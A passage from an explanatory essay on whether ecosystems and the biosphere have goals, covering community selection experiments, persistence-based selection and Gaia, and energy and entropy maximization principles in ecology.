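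Lean and colleagues accept the measurements but not the inference. They imagine communities that form from whatever species turn up and whose members later scatter at random. If different genetic lines of tree happen to gather different neighbours, *H*² will be positive even though no community is the offspring of another. And if a tree's genes do reliably attract certain insects, natural selection on trees is enough to explain why, and the resulting community can benefit the tree alone. The insects are then part of the tree's extended phenotype, Dawkins's term for the effects that genes have outside the body that carries them.

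Lean and colleagues show that the usual evidence for inheritance in ecosystems is weak, but they leave open whether natural communities can pass on the interactions among their members.

### Breeding whole communities

Breeders change plants and animals by choosing which of them reproduce, and some biologists have tried the same with communities. William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson (Sober's co-author) and Roberta Elias published the best-known attempt in 2000. Their miniature ecosystems contained thousands of species and millions of individuals, according to the Science News article *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving*.

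In one experiment, the researchers grew seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cabbage, in pots of soil full of microbes. Each line of the experiment had 15 pots, and they selected each line for either high or low plant weight. They mixed soil from the three pots with the heaviest or lightest plants, depending on the line, into a slurry and used it to start the next generation. In other experiments, they selected communities for breaking down a pollutant or changing the acidity of water.

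The results were modest. *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities* (Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Swenson's selected communities sometimes improved, but so did some of the controls, and overall they did not differ significantly from where they had started. Controls matter because moving soil from pot to pot can change a community even if the experimenter chooses the pots at random. In *Selection pressure on the rhizosphere microbiome can alter nitrogen use efficiency*, a nine-generation experiment with the crop *Brassica rapa*, plants in the lines selected for high growth weighed 36% more than those in control pots, while plants in lines with randomly chosen parents weighed 38% more.

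Yu, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection*, combined 13 experiments that had proper random controls. They measured each effect as the natural logarithm of the selected communities' final score divided by the controls' score, so zero means no effect. The average was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.32. In one experiment, the selected communities were about nine times better than the controls at breaking down an antifungal drug. Without that experiment, the average fell to 0.09, an improvement of roughly 9% that just missed statistical significance. Thirteen experiments are too few to rule out a real average effect. Selection worked better with more communities per line and with no mixing between them, much as the two-pond example suggests.

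Some later experiments have done better. In *Enhancing phosphate-solubilising microbial communities through artificial selection*, selected communities released more phosphate than randomly propagated ones, though not significantly more than their own parent communities. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues used a more elaborate method and got a clearer response. They built 29 communities, each with four of 11 bacterial species, and gave them four days to break down an industrial fluid. Then they picked the ten best, separated the species, and built 29 new communities that resembled those ten, sometimes swapping one species for another. After 18 rounds, the five best communities broke down 73% of the pollution, compared with 62% at the start and 63% in a control with randomly chosen parents.

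This was a real response to selection on communities, but mostly not the kind that builds complex adaptations. Most of the species had not changed detectably from their ancestors. The selected lines had included 141 of the 174 available combinations of species, so the method worked largely by searching through combinations and keeping the good ones. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues also found a pair of species that did at least as well as the best community of four.

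Simulations by the same laboratory show how much of the inheritance came from the experimenters. *Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) defines heritability as the slope of a line that predicts offspring communities' scores from their parents' scores. Heritability tends to be low for communities, because the species grow at different rates and their proportions soon change. The experimental method avoids this by restarting every community with equal numbers of each species. When Vessman and colleagues stopped doing this in the simulation, the communities lost their high performance. Selection among communities also failed to counteract selection within them. The simulated microbes could use nutrients to grow or to break down poisons, and over time each species evolved to use more of them for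 growth, like the freeloaders in the pond.

Lean and colleagues raise the same issue about Swenson's slurry. If enough soil goes from one pot to the next, the second community will almost certainly resemble the first. In nature, species migrate between ecosystems, arrive in a different order each time and disappear by chance, and usually nothing carries a sample of the whole community to a new place. The experiments show that a community can respond to selection as a unit. They also support the third premise, because the responses depended on someone copying the communities.

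### From byproducts to interests

In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen used this objection to argue that ecosystems have no interests for people to respect. Some environmental ethicists believe that people owe moral consideration to plants, which feel nothing but persistently pursue biological goals such as growing and setting seed. Ecosystems also seem to pursue goals when they recover from damage, but Cahen argued that these apparent goals are byproducts of what their organisms do, and that byproducts cannot give rise to interests. The exception would be if group selection acted on whole communities, which mainstream evolutionary theory gives little reason to believe.

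On this view, someone who poisons a lake may wrong the people who swim in it, and perhaps the fish, but not the lake.

Good evidence of selection among natural communities would undermine Cahen's argument. The argument also depends on what counts as a goal. Someone who prefers an organizational account of function could say that a clear lake has the goal of staying clear, but a murky lake would then have an equal interest in staying murky. One advantage of Cahen's view is that it avoids this conclusion, which few people who want to protect lakes would welcome.

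Williams distrusted attempts to get moral guidance from biology. In *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of his 1966 book, he complained about the steady supply of works that portray nature as benevolent and therefore as a guide to ethics. He said some of them made it seem as if loving one's neighbour depended on whether mutualism or parasitism was more common.

### Communities as partial units of selection

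One reply to the selection argument is that a unit of selection need not have every feature of an organism. The usual example is the holobiont, a host together with the microbes that live in and on it. Human gut microbes help digest food, and they do much the same jobs in everyone, although the species vary from person to person. But people pick up many of these microbes from their surroundings rather than from their parents, so Meynell and Lopez deny that holobionts are Darwinian individuals, their term for members of a population that can evolve by natural selection.

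Lean and colleagues nevertheless think natural selection can act through whole communities. They borrow the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, and interactors, which interact with their environment as wholes and so affect which replicators succeed. Suppose species A, B and C grow especially well together. Communities that contain all three produce more organisms, which enter a common pool when the communities break up. The next communities form at random from this pool, so more of them will contain all three species, even though no community has had offspring.

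This is a good reply to the claim that selection can never favour cooperation between species unless communities have offspring. It applies most naturally to short-lived communities that form again and again. But it explains only why A, B and C have traits that help them do well together, and those traits may harm other species in the same place. It also requires many communities, so it does not apply to the biosphere as a single whole.

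Meynell and Lopez defend Gaia while agreeing with Dawkins that the planet is not a Darwinian individual. They argue that it may still be an organism. Following the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Subrena Smith, they describe an organism as a system of different parts that work together to keep the system going as its materials are replaced. An organism in this sense doesn't need rivals or offspring, and being one is a matter of degree.

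They then argue that Gaia can have features shaped by selection on its parts. In the nitrogen cycle, for example, microbes that evolved by ordinary selection carry out each step. The cycle helps life persist, and Meynell and Lopez suggest that it can count as a planet-level adaptation, much as good digestion is a trait of the whole person. They add that Gaia has outlasted every species, which would make it the ultimate beneficiary of evolution.

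They are right that Dawkins's argument does not rule out the Earth being an organism in their sense. But when they call the parts of Gaia functional, they mainly mean that each part contributes to something the whole system does. This is Cummins's account of function, which cannot show that the planet has a goal.

The example does not establish the stronger claim about adaptation. Human digestion is an adaptation of the whole person partly because people who digested well left more children. Nothing similar has happened to the nitrogen cycle as a whole. The cycle helps life persist, but that does not explain why the cycle exists, just as better soil does not explain the worm's gut. The same is true of Gaia's long survival. Meynell and Lopez would need a process that kept the cycle going *because* it helped life persist. Doolittle has changed his mind since 1981 and now believes that survival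 without reproduction can provide such a process.

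## The view that survival without reproduction is enough for selection

In the early 1980s, Doolittle and Dawkins thought that a planet could evolve ways of regulating itself only if it belonged to a population of planets that reproduced. In *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* (2019), Doolittle concluded that they had been "wrong on both counts". He argues that life on Earth did have rivals and that selection can act on things that persist without reproducing. In this process, usually called persistence-based selection, what exists changes because some things last longer than others.

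### One surviving lineage

Most evolutionary biologists think everything now alive descends from one ancestor, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), which lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade, so present-day life is a single clade. Doolittle points out that LUCA was already a fairly sophisticated cell and must have had competitors. Some of them presumably founded clades that later died out, perhaps because their genetic material was less stable or they were worse at picking up useful genes from other organisms. On this account, the clades on the early Earth formed the population that selection needs, which Dawkins had looked for on other planets.

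A clade cannot reproduce, because any descendant it has is part of it. It can only last or die out. Doolittle sees this as an advantage, because a clade needs no parents and only has to keep resembling itself. This avoids the problem of inheritance in ecosystems, which have "too many parents", a phrase he takes from Godfrey-Smith.

Doolittle thinks a clade will tend to last longer if it has many species, if they live in varied ways and places, and if they cooperate, for instance by recycling nutrients. No single species has these properties, and selection among organisms can even work against them. His example is microbes in a chemostat, a vessel that holds growing cells at a constant density. Suppose a mutation makes a cell's descendants vary in the temperature at which they grow best. While the temperature stays constant, many of these cells grow badly, so selection among cells works against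 the mutation. But if the temperature swings, the varied lineage may outlast the uniform ones.

Hermida and Okasha (2025) criticise Doolittle in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, but they agree that a byproduct of selection on individuals can acquire a function for something larger. For example, natural selection may favour animals that leave their birthplace because they avoid inbreeding, and the species then happens to spread over a wide area. If widespread species die out less often *because* they are widespread, a wide range has a function for the species. They contrast this with grey squirrels driving red squirrels extinct by foraging better, where competition between individual squirrels already explains why the grey species survives.

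### How survival alone changes a population

Suppose there are 1,000 lineages and that none of them reproduces. Each has a 1% chance of dying out in any million years, except for 100 lineages with a trait that halves the risk to 0.5%. After *t* million years, the expected numbers left are

- 900 × 0.99<sup>*t*</sup> without the trait
- 100 × 0.995<sup>*t*</sup> with it.

| Millions of years | Lineages without the trait | Lineages with the trait | Share with the trait |
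|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 329 | 61 | 16% |
| 250 | 73 | 29 | 28% |
| 500 | 6 | 8 | 58% |

After 500 million years, about 0.7% of the ordinary lineages and 8% of the carriers are left, so carriers make up 58% of the survivors. No lineage has had offspring or gained the trait, which has become common only because the lineages without it died out faster. Evolving this way uses up most of the lineages, since about 986 of the 1,000 have died out and nothing has replaced them.

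Doolittle adds, drawing on a model he proposed in 2014, that lineages can also gain such traits by chance, and that a lineage which lasts longer has more time to gain another. Suppose a new trait appears once every 500 million years on average, and each one halves the remaining risk of extinction. A lineage with no such traits has about a 17% chance of gaining one before it dies out. The chance of gaining another is about 29% for a lineage with one trait and 44% for a lineage with two. In ordinary natural selection, a successful mutation spreads to many offspring, in which further mutations can occur, whereas here a successful trait gives the lineage more time to gain others. The argument does not require helpful accidents to be more common than harmful ones, because lineages that suffer harmful ones tend to disappear.

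### Why one lineage is not enough

An equation devised by George Price shows what changes when there is only one lineage. Let *z* be 1 for a lineage with the trait and 0 for one without it, and let *w* be 1 if the lineage survives and 0 if it dies out. If *Z* is the share of lineages with the trait and *W* is the share that survive, then

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *W* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *W*

The covariance term measures selection, and is positive when lineages with the trait survive more often. The other term measures changes within the surviving lineages. In the worked example no lineage changes, so the whole rise from 10% to 58% is due to selection. With a single lineage, the covariance is always zero because there are no other lineages to compare it with, so any change must have happened within that lineage.

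Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia* (2023), argues that Gaia can still have adaptations if selection acts on something smaller, such as ecosystems. Selection among the planet's parts can change the planet. But what helps one ecosystem outlast another need not help the planet, so someone would have to show that it does.

LUCA's rivals do provide a population, but Hermida and Okasha object that most of the traits the Gaia hypothesis is meant to explain appeared long after those rivals died out, when only one clade was left. Doolittle replies that a clade keeps generating its own population, since its branches are always competing to be the ancestors of all future life. Hermida and Okasha see little reason to expect one branch to win, and think life would be less resilient if one did. They add that selection among branches cannot explain adaptations of life as a whole. This seems right,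 because a stable climate that benefits every branch equally cannot explain why some branches outlast others.

Doolittle's other candidates for selection are nutrient cycles. His slogan is "it's the song, not the singer." A cycle can continue while different microbes take over its steps, as a song can outlive the people who first sang it. Different versions of the nitrogen cycle, for example, might compete for the same limited supply of nitrogen. Boyle and colleagues (2025) modelled this kind of competition. In their model, variants of a cycle compete through their effects on the climate, and chemical feedbacks can make the outcome irreversible.

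This is more promising because one planet can contain several cycles. But Hermida and Okasha point out that it is hard to tell whether two cycles compete or cooperate. And if Doolittle combines all the cycles into one planetary unit, as he thinks Gaian adaptations require, the population again has only one member.

### Only survivors can ask

Even if a trait did help life to last, a single case could not show it. Hermida and Okasha compare this to tossing a coin that may be weighted towards heads. If it lands heads on a single toss, we cannot tell whether the weighting was responsible.

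The normal remedy is to toss the coin more times. Life on Earth has survived many dangers, but this apparent run of heads is poor evidence because of observer selection, the bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers can exist. Whether half of all planets with life keep it for four billion years or only one in a billion do, anyone living on one that has kept it that long will look back on an unbroken history.

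The same goes for particular events in that history. Lenton, Daines and colleagues, in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), note that oxygen had to rise to near its present level before animals with brains like ours could exist. So the rise of oxygen on Earth doesn't show that oxygen tends to rise on planets with life.

Observer selection also limits what survival alone can explain. In the worked example, an observer in a surviving lineage would probably find that the lineage has the protective trait, even though lineages had no tendency to acquire it. Arthur and Wilkinson call selection by survival almost a tautology in its simplest form, since whatever has survived must have properties that allowed it to survive. They think it becomes a real explanation once the survivors can also change, as in Doolittle's model.

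### Stable states of a single planet

Sequential selection could operate on a single planet. Lenton and colleagues trace the idea to the homeostat, a machine that the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s. Whenever one of the four variables it controlled left its permitted range, the machine repeatedly rewired itself at random until all four stayed in range.

Lenton and colleagues suggest that a biosphere searches in a similarly blind way:

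1. Organisms evolve some new ability that changes their surroundings.
2. If the change settles into a stable state, that state lasts until a further innovation or an outside shock upsets it.
3. If the change makes conditions worse, most life may die. The survivors start again, and their new effects on the planet may or may not be stable.

The planet spends most of its time in stable states because unstable ones end quickly. Lenton and colleagues describe this process as "satisficing rather than optimising" because it stops at any state that is good enough and cannot refine that state.

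A system can also survive several disturbances by luck and then be destroyed by another. In Greenhouse World, one of the models Lenton and colleagues review, communities of organisms affect the temperature of a shared atmosphere, and new species sometimes arrive and upset them. The community typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before an arrival set off a chain of extinctions that killed everything. A stable state doesn't have to suit life, either. Lenton and colleagues think most rocky planets like the Earth might settle into conditions very different from ours.

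Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduce sequential selection to a dice game. The die is a planet, and the number it shows is how many steps it stays in its present state before the next roll. An ordinary six-sided die gives an average of 3.5. But someone who looks at the die at a random moment will see a higher number on average, because the long periods take up more of the time:

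(1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5² + 6²) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 91/21 ≈ 4.3

A die's thousandth roll is no more likely to be a six than its first. Similarly, this simple kind of sequential selection explains why an observer would probably arrive during a stable period, but it gives no reason to expect stable periods to become longer.

### Entropic Gaia

Arthur and Nicholson argue that stable periods do tend to lengthen if a biosphere carries something over from one state to the next. In another version of their game, the die starts with one face and gains a face each time it lands on its highest number. A die with *M* faces needs about *M* rolls to do this, and each roll lasts about *M*/2 steps, so the next face takes about *M*²/2 steps to arrive. After *t* steps the die has roughly (6*t*)<sup>1/3</sup> faces, and the average number showing is

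(2(6*t*)<sup>1/3</sup> + 1) / 3

Stability is about 12 after a thousand steps and about 120 after a million. It keeps growing, but a thousandfold increase in time brings only a tenfold increase in stability.

The trend depends on the rule that the die never loses a face, but a real catastrophe could destroy the variety a biosphere had built up. Arthur and Nicholson (2022), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest several ways variety could survive on Earth. Some microbes can lie dormant for very long periods, species can retreat to places where the climate is still mild, and microbes pass genes to other species that may outlive them.

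Arthur and Nicholson call the resulting tendency entropic. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of ways a system's parts can be arranged to produce the same overall state. They picture a particle bouncing through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one before. The particle takes longest to leave the largest box, so it will probably be there, although no force pushes it there. Large and diverse biospheres correspond to the large boxes.

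Their main evidence comes from a computer model called Tangled Nature. Every organism has a genome of 20 ones and zeros, which allows about a million species. The modellers assign the effects of species on one another at random. An organism of species *i* is more likely to reproduce the higher its fitness, which is

*f*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *J*<sub>ij</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> *K*<sub>ij</sub>*N*<sub>j</sub> − *μN*

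apart from a tiny extra term that prevents runaway growth. *N*<sub>j</sub> is the number of organisms of species *j*, *n*<sub>j</sub> is their share of the total population *N*, and *J*<sub>ij</sub> is how much they help species *i* directly. *K*<sub>ij</sub> is how much they damage the environment for species *i*. Either number can be negative, so species can also harm one another or improve the environment. The last term, *μN*, is the cost of crowding.

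A run typically settles into a core of a few abundant species that help one another, along with many rare species. Eventually a mutant appears that benefits enough from the core to multiply at its expense. The core collapses, and a new one forms from the species that remain. In a large population, crowding is worse and a mutant needs more help to start multiplying, so collapses are less frequent. A large population also produces more rare species from which the next core can form.

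Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times. On average, the population and the number of species rose with the logarithm of time, and collapses became rarer. When they ran it without mutation, the average population of the surviving runs still rose, but only because the runs with small populations had died out. With mutation, most runs lasted to the end, so the loss of failed runs cannot explain the trend.

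Arthur and Nicholson also expected habitability to increase. They define it by the effect that species have, through the environment, on how large a population the planet can support. This effect was consistently positive but did not clearly increase. The model is therefore better evidence that communities become harder to disrupt than that life keeps improving its surroundings.

In *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, Arthur and Nicholson added temperature to the model. All species did best at 100 units, but the planet would have been at 105 without life. Each species had a small, randomly assigned warming or cooling effect. Some runs settled into a hot state with few organisms, and others into a cooler state with many. The share of surviving runs in the cooler state rose over time. Only about 9% of runs had died out after 100,000 generations, too few to explain the rise, so many runs must have switched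 from the hot state to the cooler one.

Yet regulation did little to help life survive. Over a wide range of background temperatures, about as many runs survived when Arthur and Nicholson prevented organisms from affecting the temperature. Regulation mainly allowed planets far from the ideal temperature to support large populations. In this model, selection among planets for persistence would hardly favour regulation, which is a problem for the idea that regulation exists because it helps life to last.

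Earth scientist Tim Lenton hopes to test entropic Gaia in ways that allow for observer selection. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (Lenton, 2025) argues that if biospheres don't tend to become more stable, upheavals caused by life should be as common late in a planet's history as early on. Entropic Gaia predicts that they become rarer. This test is useful because observers need life to have survived, but not necessarily to have had a steadily calmer history. The test is imperfect because complex animals probably need a long calm period to evolve, in which case any observers would find that their recent past had been quiet.

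Planets around other stars could provide a better test. As a star brightens, the zone where planets can have liquid water moves outwards, and planets at its inner edge become too hot. If life tends to keep its planet habitable, astronomers should find more planets with life near that inner edge than they would otherwise expect, and perhaps some even closer to the star.

### Whether this counts as Darwinian

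*Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) distinguishes three responses to the lack of natural selection among planets: reject the Gaia hypothesis, accept it on grounds unconnected with natural selection, or extend the theory of natural selection to cover it. Doolittle has chosen the third.

Hermida and Okasha think this stretches Darwin's theory too far. They borrow an example from Sober about a school class in which every child is good at music. The children may all have had lessons, or the school may have admitted only musical children. Lessons would explain how each child became musical, whereas the admissions policy would explain why the class contains these children and not others. Darwinian explanations are like the admissions policy, but sequential selection is more like the lessons because it explains how one biosphere came to have different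 features. They do not deny that this could be worth knowing, but they conclude that the traditional objection to Gaia was "basically correct".

Arthur and Wilkinson defend Gaia but still think Doolittle is wasting his effort. They consider persistence an important and understudied process, whether or not biologists call it Darwinian. In their view, Gaia has to be *consistent* with evolutionary theory but does not have to follow from it, just as nobody uses quantum mechanics to predict the weather. They also complain that Doolittle says little about the physical environment and ignores decades of computer models. Doolittle himself calls his work "purely verbal". *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, treating reproduction and inheritance as just one way for selection to accumulate improvements.

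Arthur and Wilkinson are right that a name cannot settle whether a process is real, but the kind of process matters for whether the biosphere has goals. On Wright's formula, a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does. Persistence satisfies this rather easily. Hard pebbles remain on a beach because they resisted the waves that wore away the softer stones, yet few people would say that a pebble has the goal of remaining there. Doolittle's lineages, unlike pebbles, can keep gaining new traits, which makes the comparison with organisms more reasonable. But that does not come close to showing that the one biosphere we know of has traits *because* they helped it to last.

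### Lasting by any means

If persistence-based selection has shaped the biosphere, it has favoured whatever helps life last. Doolittle expects this to include having many species that live in many places and recycle one another's waste. But selection would favour this diversity only as far as it helped life to last, and Hermida and Okasha warn that the connection between diversity and resilience is not straightforward. Persistence-based selection would favour a few kinds of hardy microbe deep underground over a world of forests and coral reefs if the microbes were less likely to die out.

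Survival alone is also a poor measure of how well individual organisms live. In Arthur and Nicholson's models, each collapse is an opportunity to find a more stable state, and they suggest that large catastrophes might benefit Gaia as long as some life survives. A mass extinction could then count as an improvement. None of these models includes a measure of organisms' welfare, so a lineage whose members mostly starve counts as just as successful as one whose members flourish, if both last equally long.

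## The view that ecosystems maximize energy use or entropy production

Ecologists can't tell what to measure just from knowing that selection favours whatever lasts. Since the 1920s, some scientists have looked to physics for a quantity that ecosystems increase as they develop. They have proposed several, which do not always increase together.

### Maximum power

Alfred Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) that natural selection increases the flow of energy through the living world. Organisms compete for energy that can do work, and those that capture more of it and use it to survive and reproduce become more common. As long as some sunlight or food goes unused, selection also favours organisms that can use it, which increases the total flow instead of just redirecting it. Lotka concluded that selection tends to make the flow as large as possible, "so far as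 compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject".

He acknowledged that selection can only act on the variants that arise, so he had to assume that suitable ones eventually would. Where the supply of energy is fixed, he expected the most economical organisms to win. He also admitted that nobody had yet established what "compatible with the constraints" meant, which makes it hard to say what would refute him. The best candidate is an ecosystem where usable energy goes unused for a long time even though organisms that could profit from it are present.

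The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton made the idea more specific in 1955. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, explain their reasoning with a pulley, on which a falling weight lifts a load. A light load shoots up, but the pulley delivers very little. A load almost as heavy as the weight rises very slowly. Let *x* be the load as a fraction of the falling weight, and suppose the speed is proportional to the difference between the two. The useful power is then proportional to

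*x* (1 − *x*)

which is greatest when *x* is 0.5, so that half the energy becomes heat. Odum and Pinkerton proposed that systems which prevail in competition run at about this efficiency. The exact figure depends on the assumption about speed. A frictionless pulley released from rest delivers the most power when the load is about 62% of the weight.

Howard Odum applied this "maximum power principle" to organisms, ecosystems, hurricanes and stars, but Hall says Odum never really tested it. Hall and two colleagues later tried to test it in the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. They predicted that net photosynthesis, their measure of useful power, would be highest partway up the mountain, and it was. Near sea level, heat makes the trees respire more of what they produce, and near the top, clouds block the sunlight. This is weak evidence for the principle, because heat and cloud would produce the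 same pattern even if forests maximized nothing. A better test would compare the forest at one elevation with other forests that could grow there.

Lotka's argument works best for organisms, since those that gather more energy can usually have more offspring. Hall and McWhirter note that Lotka and Howard Odum were vague about whether selection also acts on whole systems, and that scientists now usually explain the result by selection on individuals. The greater flow of energy through the ecosystem would then be a byproduct of that selection.

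### From young to mature ecosystems

Howard's brother, Eugene Odum (1969), in *The Strategy of Ecosystem Development*, described what happens as an abandoned field turns into a forest, or bare rock acquires soil and plants. Ecologists call this process succession. He drew up a table of 24 trends, including these:

| Property | Young ecosystem | Mature ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Production divided by respiration | Above or below 1 | Close to 1 |
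| Production per unit of biomass | High | Low |
| Biomass supported per unit of energy flow | Low | High |
| Food chains | Simple, mostly grazing | Webs, mostly based on dead matter |
| Nutrient cycles | Open | Closed |
| Variety of species | Low | High |
| Entropy | High | Low |

As an ecosystem develops, each unit of energy supports more living matter. Eugene Odum thought the community itself drove this development, within limits set by the physical environment, and that the overall "strategy" was to gain protection from disturbances. Depending on the ecosystem, this might take a season or several centuries. An undisturbed ecosystem that kept developing while these trends reversed would be evidence against his view.

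Some of the trends do occur. *Benchmarking Successional Progress in a Quantitative Food Web* followed the plankton of Lake Constance through the year. Production per unit of biomass peaked at 0.24 per day early in the succession, when small, fast-growing algae dominated, then declined steadily as larger, slower organisms took over.

But a regular trend isn't necessarily a strategy. Fast-growing species tend to arrive first and slower ones tend to outlast them, which is enough to explain the decline in Lake Constance. The trend in the first row is true almost by definition, because an ecosystem that has stopped gaining biomass must be using up organic matter as fast as it produces it, unless some is entering or leaving.

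### Ascendency

The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz wanted a single number for how much an ecosystem has developed. His measure, ascendency, combines the amount of material or energy that flows through the food web with how strictly the web channels it:

*A* = Σ *T*<sub>ij</sub> log₂ (*T*<sub>ij</sub> *T* / *O*<sub>i</sub> *I*<sub>j</sub>)

*T*<sub>ij</sub> is the flow from part *i* to part *j*, *T* is the sum of all the flows, *O*<sub>i</sub> is the total flow out of *i*, and *I*<sub>j</sub> is the total flow into *j*. The logarithm is large when knowing where material came from greatly helps you predict where it will go next.

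In an invented pond, nitrogen moves among algae, animals and bacteria, and none enters or leaves. If each part sends 10 units to each of the other two, each of the six flows contributes 10 log₂ (10 × 60 / (20 × 20)), or about 5.8. If the nitrogen instead moves in a single loop, from algae to animals to bacteria and back to algae, each of the three flows is 20 units and contributes about 31.7.

| Arrangement | Total flow | Ascendency |
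|---|---|---|
| Every part sends 10 units to each of the others | 60 | 35 |
| A single loop, with 20 units in each link | 60 | 95 |
| Every part sends 30 units to each of the others | 180 | 105 |

Ulanowicz expected positive feedback to raise ascendency during succession unless something major disturbs the ecosystem. When each member of a feedback loop helps the next one grow, the loop draws in more material, and members that contribute more tend to replace those that contribute less. A sustained fall in ascendency in an undisturbed ecosystem would be evidence against his prediction.

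The single loop is fragile because breaking any link stops everything. Ulanowicz accepted that ecosystems also need spare routes, which lower ascendency, so he did not expect it to rise without limit. The table's last row shows a more serious problem. The nitrogen there is no better organized than in the first row, but three times as much of it is moving. Ulanowicz described nutrient pollution in a lake as raising ascendency in this way, with the extra flow outweighing a loss of organization. A lake that fertilizer has turned green could therefore score higher than it did when it was clear.

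### Maximum entropy production

Energy never disappears, but it becomes less useful. The chemical energy in a log can boil water, but the same energy spread as slight warmth through a room's air can do almost nothing. Entropy measures this loss of usefulness. When *W* watts of usable power turn into heat at an absolute temperature of *T* kelvin, they produce entropy at a rate of *W*/*T*. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system cannot fall, but the law does not set how fast it must rise. According to the maximum entropy production principle, systems with many ways to arrange themselves tend to settle into states that produce entropy as fast as their constraints allow.

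Its best-known success is in climate science. Winds and ocean currents carry heat from the tropics to the poles. A heat flow *F* from a warm region at *T*<sub>h</sub> to a cold one at *T*<sub>c</sub> produces entropy at the rate

*F* (1/*T*<sub>c</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>h</sub>)

Entropy production is zero if no heat flows, or if so much flows that the temperatures become equal, so the maximum lies in between. In 1975 Garth Paltridge assumed that the Earth's climate sits at this maximum and calculated temperatures that roughly matched the real ones.

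The physicist Roderick Dewar tried to explain why by arguing that the great majority of ways a complicated system could behave within its constraints produce entropy at close to the maximum rate, so we should expect to see that rate. Axel Kleidon, an Earth scientist, extended the idea to the biosphere, arguing that life moves the planet closer to the maximum by giving it more ways to vary, for example in how dark its surface is.

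Joseph Vallino, an ecologist, added that he expects living systems to maximize entropy production averaged over a period, given their supplies of light, food and nutrients. Organisms can store food or prepare for sunrise, which produces less entropy now but more in the long run. A rock rolling downhill, by contrast, takes the steepest path and may get stuck in a ditch. It would count against Vallino's claim if a community settled into a state that produced less entropy than another state available to it.

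### Tests in a pond, a forest and simple food webs

*Using Maximum Entropy Production to Describe Microbial Biogeochemistry Over Time and Space* (Vallino and Huber, 2018) tests the idea that ecosystems maximize entropy production in Siders Pond, Massachusetts, which is 15 metres deep and has permanent layers of fresher and saltier water. Vallino and Huber measured light, oxygen, sulfide and other quantities at eight depths over 24 hours. Their model has eight groups of organisms that carry out 28 reactions. A conventional model would need 89 biological parameters, such as growth rates, but theirs has only one, the period over which to maximize entropy production. A computer works out which allocation of organisms to reactions achieves the maximum.

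They tried periods of six hours and three days. The three-day version came closer to the measurements for six of nine quantities, and the six-hour version for the other three. The versions differ because water absorbs sunlight even without algae, so growing algae adds little entropy production over six hours. Over three days it adds more, because the new algae absorb more light later. The three-day version produced 71% more entropy over the six days they compared.

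Both versions of the model put oxygen near the surface and sulfide below, as in the real pond, but many of the amounts were wrong. Sulfide reached 7,000 millimoles per cubic metre in the pond, compared with 2,100 in the three-day version and 900 in the other. This is still a respectable result for a model with so little biological tuning. But Vallino and Huber did not compare it with a model in which organisms maximize their own growth, so the result doesn't show that maximizing entropy production explains the match.

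*The Role of Vegetation on the Ecosystem Radiative Entropy Budget* compared ecosystems at different stages of succession in Duke Forest, North Carolina, using their exchange of radiation with the sky to calculate entropy production. Entropy production rose and then fell as succession progressed, contrary to what many supporters of the principle expect, which is that mature ecosystems produce the most. None of the 64 sites in the wider study exceeded 95% of the calculated maximum. A supporter could fairly call 95% close, but that does not explain why entropy production fell in the later stages of succession.

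Meysman and Bruers (2010), in *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, found a more basic problem in standard models of food webs on the sea floor. When bacteria fed on dead matter and nothing ate the bacteria, the stable state was always the one with the highest entropy production. This was no longer true when the models included a predator. The state with bacteria alone produced more entropy than the state with both, but it was unstable, because any predators that arrived would multiply and keep the bacteria down. Less of the food then turned into heat. When the predator could also eat the dead matter, supplying more food sometimes lowered entropy production.

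A defender can reply that these models fix the set of species and their abilities, whereas the principle applies to systems that can reorganize in many ways. Real communities might acquire new species that use the leftover food. But the principle then becomes a claim that evolution or migration will eventually supply such species, much like the assumption Lotka had to make. Meysman and Bruers did find support for a weaker claim, because every living system in their models produced more entropy than the same system without life.

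### Conflicting quantities and movable boundaries

These principles can make conflicting predictions about the same ecosystem. Eugene Odum expected production per unit of biomass to fall as an ecosystem matures. According to the physicist Eric Chaisson's theory, which *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* reviews, energy flow per unit of mass rises throughout cosmic evolution. *What did Lotka really say?* concludes that Lotka's principle matches either maximum or minimum entropy production only under strict extra conditions.

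Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, reply that the principles may describe different phases. In their account, a young ecosystem puts its energy into growth and maximizes power, but once it matures and stops growing, it turns all the energy it can get into heat and maximizes entropy production. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the principles, and ecologists can test it, but the later decline in Duke Forest counts against it.

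Some of the disagreement is only about words, because "entropy" can refer to different quantities. Eugene Odum's table shows entropy falling as ecosystems mature, which is compatible with high entropy production if order builds up inside the ecosystem while heat leaves it. An unrelated statistical entropy measures how little a researcher knows. Ulanowicz's *Information Across the Ecological Hierarchy* describes how John Harte uses it to predict the distribution of species and body sizes without assuming any ecological mechanism. Harte's success is not evidence that ecosystems maximize heat production.

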